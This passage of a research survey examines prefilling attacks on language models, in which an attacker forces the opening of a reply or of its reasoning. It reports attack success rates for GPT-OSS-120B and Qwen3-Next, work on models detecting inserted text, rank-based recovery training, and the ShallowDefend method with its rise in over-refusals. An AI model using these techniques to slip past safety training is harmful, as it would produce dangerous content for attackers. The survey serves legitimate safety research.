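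The study recorded outputs, not token probabilities, and left a systematic test of opening length to later work. Its results fit both shallow alignment and a strong pull towards coherent text. Bach and colleagues found that the changes from safety training were concentrated in early token positions, but mostly in much smaller models than the six compared here.

### Where a reasoning model's answer begins

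Several of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first tokens begin an analysis that may neither agree nor refuse. "The first few tokens" could therefore mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer, which may be thousands of tokens apart. Safety training could act on either, or on the point in the reasoning that determines whether the model complies.

Struppek and colleagues mainly forced the start of the reasoning in reasoning models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GLM and Kimi families. Successful attacks usually produced harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the answer. They still counted these outputs as successes because the harmful content was typically well organised, often as numbered steps or working code. Anyone running an open-weight model can read its reasoning. A judge who saw only the answer would have recorded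 many of these outputs as failures.

A refusal after pages of harmful reasoning is not good evidence that a model learned to stop partway through harmful text. When the reasoning ends, the model begins its answer without an opening written by the attacker, at the point where it would normally start a refusal. Training that changed only the first few tokens of the answer could therefore produce this refusal, even though it looks like very deep alignment when depth is counted from the first generated token.

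GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused when the team forced the start of its reasoning. When the team left the reasoning stage empty and forced the start of the answer instead, the attack almost always worked.

| Forced opening | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning, any general kind | 25% | 75% |
| In the reasoning, best general kind | at most 25% | about 32% |
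| In the answer, best general kind | 92.2% | not reported |
| Tailored to the model | 92.2% | 54.8% |
| Tailored, with the reasoning cut short | not reported | 83.8% |

(The team did not report separate results for openings in Qwen3-Next's answers because the model largely ignored the signal to skip its reasoning.)

GPT-OSS-120B had the same weights in every row. With general openings, its apparent robustness depended almost entirely on where the opening was placed, so no single success rate can describe how deep its safety training is. The most likely explanation is that the model normally decides whether to refuse while it reasons, so an opening placed after an empty reasoning stage would bypass that decision.

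GPT-OSS-120B became much worse at maths when it skipped its reasoning, so its compliance might have been another symptom of the same disruption. The tailored opening makes that less likely, because it was just as successful as the best general opening but left maths accuracy only 4.8 percentage points below normal. The harmful answers were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens instead of 1,754.

Struppek and colleagues regard GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking as real progress because general openings placed in the reasoning worked less often on them than on other models. Both remained vulnerable to openings written for the specific model. The team says it did little to refine these openings, so the rates in the table are probably not upper limits.

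### Recognising inserted text

A model may also resist an opening because the text does not look like its own. The style may differ from the model's, or the text may state a view the model rarely states.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this on questions with two possible answers where a model consistently preferred one. They inserted text on the model's side of the conversation. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, and it never flagged untampered text. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong.

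A mismatch in style seemed to affect mainly whether a model's output identified the inserted text as foreign, while a mismatch with the model's preferences seemed to affect mainly whether it returned to its usual answer. A model can therefore abandon an inserted opening without reporting it, and a researcher reading the output would not see why.

This makes a failed prefilling attack harder to interpret. A model may refuse after a forced opening because the opening is unlike anything it would write. Its probabilities for later tokens then favour refusal, but only after text of that kind. If the model began to comply in its own words, it might continue. Safety recovery examples could teach the same narrow response, since their harmful openings come from another model or an altered copy.

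The evidence for this is indirect. The main benchmark concerned preferences, not harmful requests, and models failed to detect most insertions even when asked about them. In more realistic tests with longer tasks, how often models disowned inserted turns depended strongly on the dataset and even on hidden formatting quirks. Comparing forced openings from another model with openings sampled from the target model, matched for content, would show how much of a model's resistance comes from recognizing that an opening isn't its own.

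### What ranks just below a refusal

Recovery training made models refuse after harmful openings and increased their divergence from the base model at later positions, so by both measures their alignment had become deeper. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, found that such models can still have harmful continuations among their 20 most probable next tokens.

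The paper argues that training should teach a model to rank tokens in the right order as well as match their probabilities. In recovery examples, a refusal always follows a harmful start. A model that had fully learned this pattern would rank the harmful continuation as low as the other tokens that never follow in the examples. But a model can give refusal a very high probability while barely lowering the harmful continuation's rank.

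An invented example shows how. After a harmful opening, a model gives 0.90 to a token that continues the harmful answer and 0.001 to a token that begins a refusal. Further training raises the refusal token to 0.99 and shrinks every other probability by the same factor. The harmful token falls to about 0.009, but it still ranks second. The divergence between the model before and after this training is

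$$D = 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.001} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.999} \approx 6.8 \text{ nats}$$

That is larger than the gap one would expect at the first token of an ordinary refusal. The model's ranking of all the other tokens would be exactly what it was before, but it would refuse 99 times in 100 in a prefilling test, and the divergence would make the change look profound.

Ordinary training also does little to correct the order. When the refusal token has a probability of 0.99, the loss at that position is about 0.01, however the remaining 1% is divided. Supervised training lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so a harmful token at 0.009 receives less than a hundredth of the largest possible push.

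Bach and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which complied after a forced opening but kept a tendency to refuse that was too weak to prevent compliance. In both cases, sampled replies show only the stronger tendency.

PRESTO, a method proposed in the ICML paper, is meant to change the ranks by adding a training term that regulates how much attention the model pays to the tokens of a harmful opening. It improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark for harmful replies, by up to 4.7 times across three open models, under the same attack that had exposed the problem. Targeting attention fits Kwon's finding that harmful content became much less common when later tokens were blocked from attending to a forced opening.

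Rank also has limits as a measure of depth. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so a top-20 rank is high, but a token with that rank can still have a probability of only one in a million. An agreeable word may well rank just as high at the start of an ordinary refusal, where safety training clearly had an effect. Ranks at that first position would be a useful baseline for judging ranks later in a reply.

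### Moving the decision to an assessment

An early peak in divergence can make a model look more fragile than it is, just as refusal after a forced opening can overstate how much training changed it. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, deliberately kept the effect of training near the start of the reply. Its models write an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the answer.

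The method defends against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The team trained the models by reinforcement learning on such conversations, mixed with harmless ones. In the simpler of two versions, the reward depended only on whether the written decision was right for the conversation and whether any answer followed it. The table gives this version's average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks.

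| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Told to assess and decide, no further training | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Told to assess and decide, trained | 90.4% | 93.4% |

The improvement had drawbacks. Refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The models were also less reliable against attacks written by people, against which the trained Llama model was safe in 58.5% of cases.

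The team measured where training had changed the model by comparing the trained and untrained versions under the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment would be, peaked near where the decision usually comes rather than at an opening refusal, and then faded. Throughout, both versions stayed far from the ordinary chat model, which had no instruction to assess anything. That chat model is the "base" in this comparison, so the curve does not show what the chat model's original safety training had changed.

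The curve is weaker evidence than it first appears. The team gave every version the same text, the ordinary chat model's reply, which contained no assessment and no decision. The decision's position on the graph comes from replies that the models wrote separately. The trained and untrained versions might have converged because the text was ordinary prose by then, rather than because a decision had already been made.

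A test that overwrote the decision gives firmer support. On 104 held-out attacks, the team replaced the model's assessment and decision with a standard text ending in a chosen decision, and let the model write only the answer. Even the untrained versions gave safe answers every time after a forced "refuse", but they became much less safe after a forced "comply". The decision therefore controlled the answer in models that had received no new training, much as a few words of refusal had made base models safe in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

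After a forced "comply", the trained versions stayed far safer than the untrained ones. The Llama version trained on the simpler reward was almost as safe as when it wrote its own decision. Training had evidently changed the answer as well as the decision, but the curve alone would not have shown this because the measured divergence had largely faded by then.

It is also surprising given how that version was trained. Once the decision is written, almost nothing the model writes next can change the reward. By the policy-gradient formula, the answer's tokens should then receive almost no signal on average. Young reasons the same way about tokens written after harm is settled. The effect on the answer most likely came from parameters shared across all positions. Young expected such sharing to change later probabilities without making a model more likely to abandon a harmful answer. The forced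 "comply" does not test that prediction directly, because the model had not yet written anything harmful.

Another test did put harmful text into the answer, adding the first tokens of a harmful reply after a forced "refuse" and letting the model continue. A handful of these tokens removed most of the untrained versions' safety. The trained Llama model held up well against short passages and weakened gradually as they grew longer, but training helped the Qwen model only a little. All the models eventually became less safe.

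Whether a decision concentrated early in the output is fragile therefore depends on who can write there. Someone who can only send messages has to influence the decision through them, and the trained models resisted most such attempts, but someone who controls the whole sequence can replace the decision or continue past it. *ShallowDefend* was designed only for attackers who can just send messages. Its results are a reason not to treat a peak near the start of the output as a weakness in itself, since the same peak could come from a stock apology or from a judgement about the whole conversation.

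### An attack that outsiders can no longer run

Outside researchers cannot measure how the newest Claude models behave after a forced opening. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 5 February without support for prefilling. Later models don't support it either. According to Anthropic, prefilling was already unavailable in 2025 when Claude used extended thinking, its reasoning mode, so outsiders could not have taken the tests done on open reasoning models and repeated them on Claude in that mode.

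Anthropic's documentation says that models now follow instructions well enough to make prefilling unnecessary for most uses, and does not present the change as a safety measure. One of the former uses it lists is getting around unnecessary refusals, for which it now recommends clear prompting. Older models still support prefilling, but the current prompting guide covers only one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5.

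Rejecting these requests stops the attack for anyone who reaches the model through Anthropic's interface, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The software rejects the request before the model computes anything, so a user would get the same error whether safety training had changed only the model's first token or had taught it to stop at any point in a harmful answer.

The change also removes the most direct outside test of the difference. A researcher can still sample replies to a request until the model writes an agreeable opening itself. If it does so once in 10,000 replies, collecting 100 continuations would take about a million requests. Asking for the opening in the prompt would take fewer requests, but the results would be as hard to interpret as those of prefix injection in 2023.

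Anthropic's own automated auditor can still write part of a reply and have Claude Opus 4.6 continue it, according to the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Anthropic kept this ability mainly because it helps a little in getting Claude to describe itself. The company told the model that scores these audits not to count the resulting behaviour towards many of the criteria, since users could no longer cause it.

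The published score instead covers full-turn prefilling, in which the auditor inserts complete harmful messages in Claude's voice earlier in the conversation. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable to this than Opus 4.5. But after a complete message, the model starts a new turn and writes its own opening, so a model with very shallow alignment could do well on this test by refusing in its first few tokens, as it normally does.
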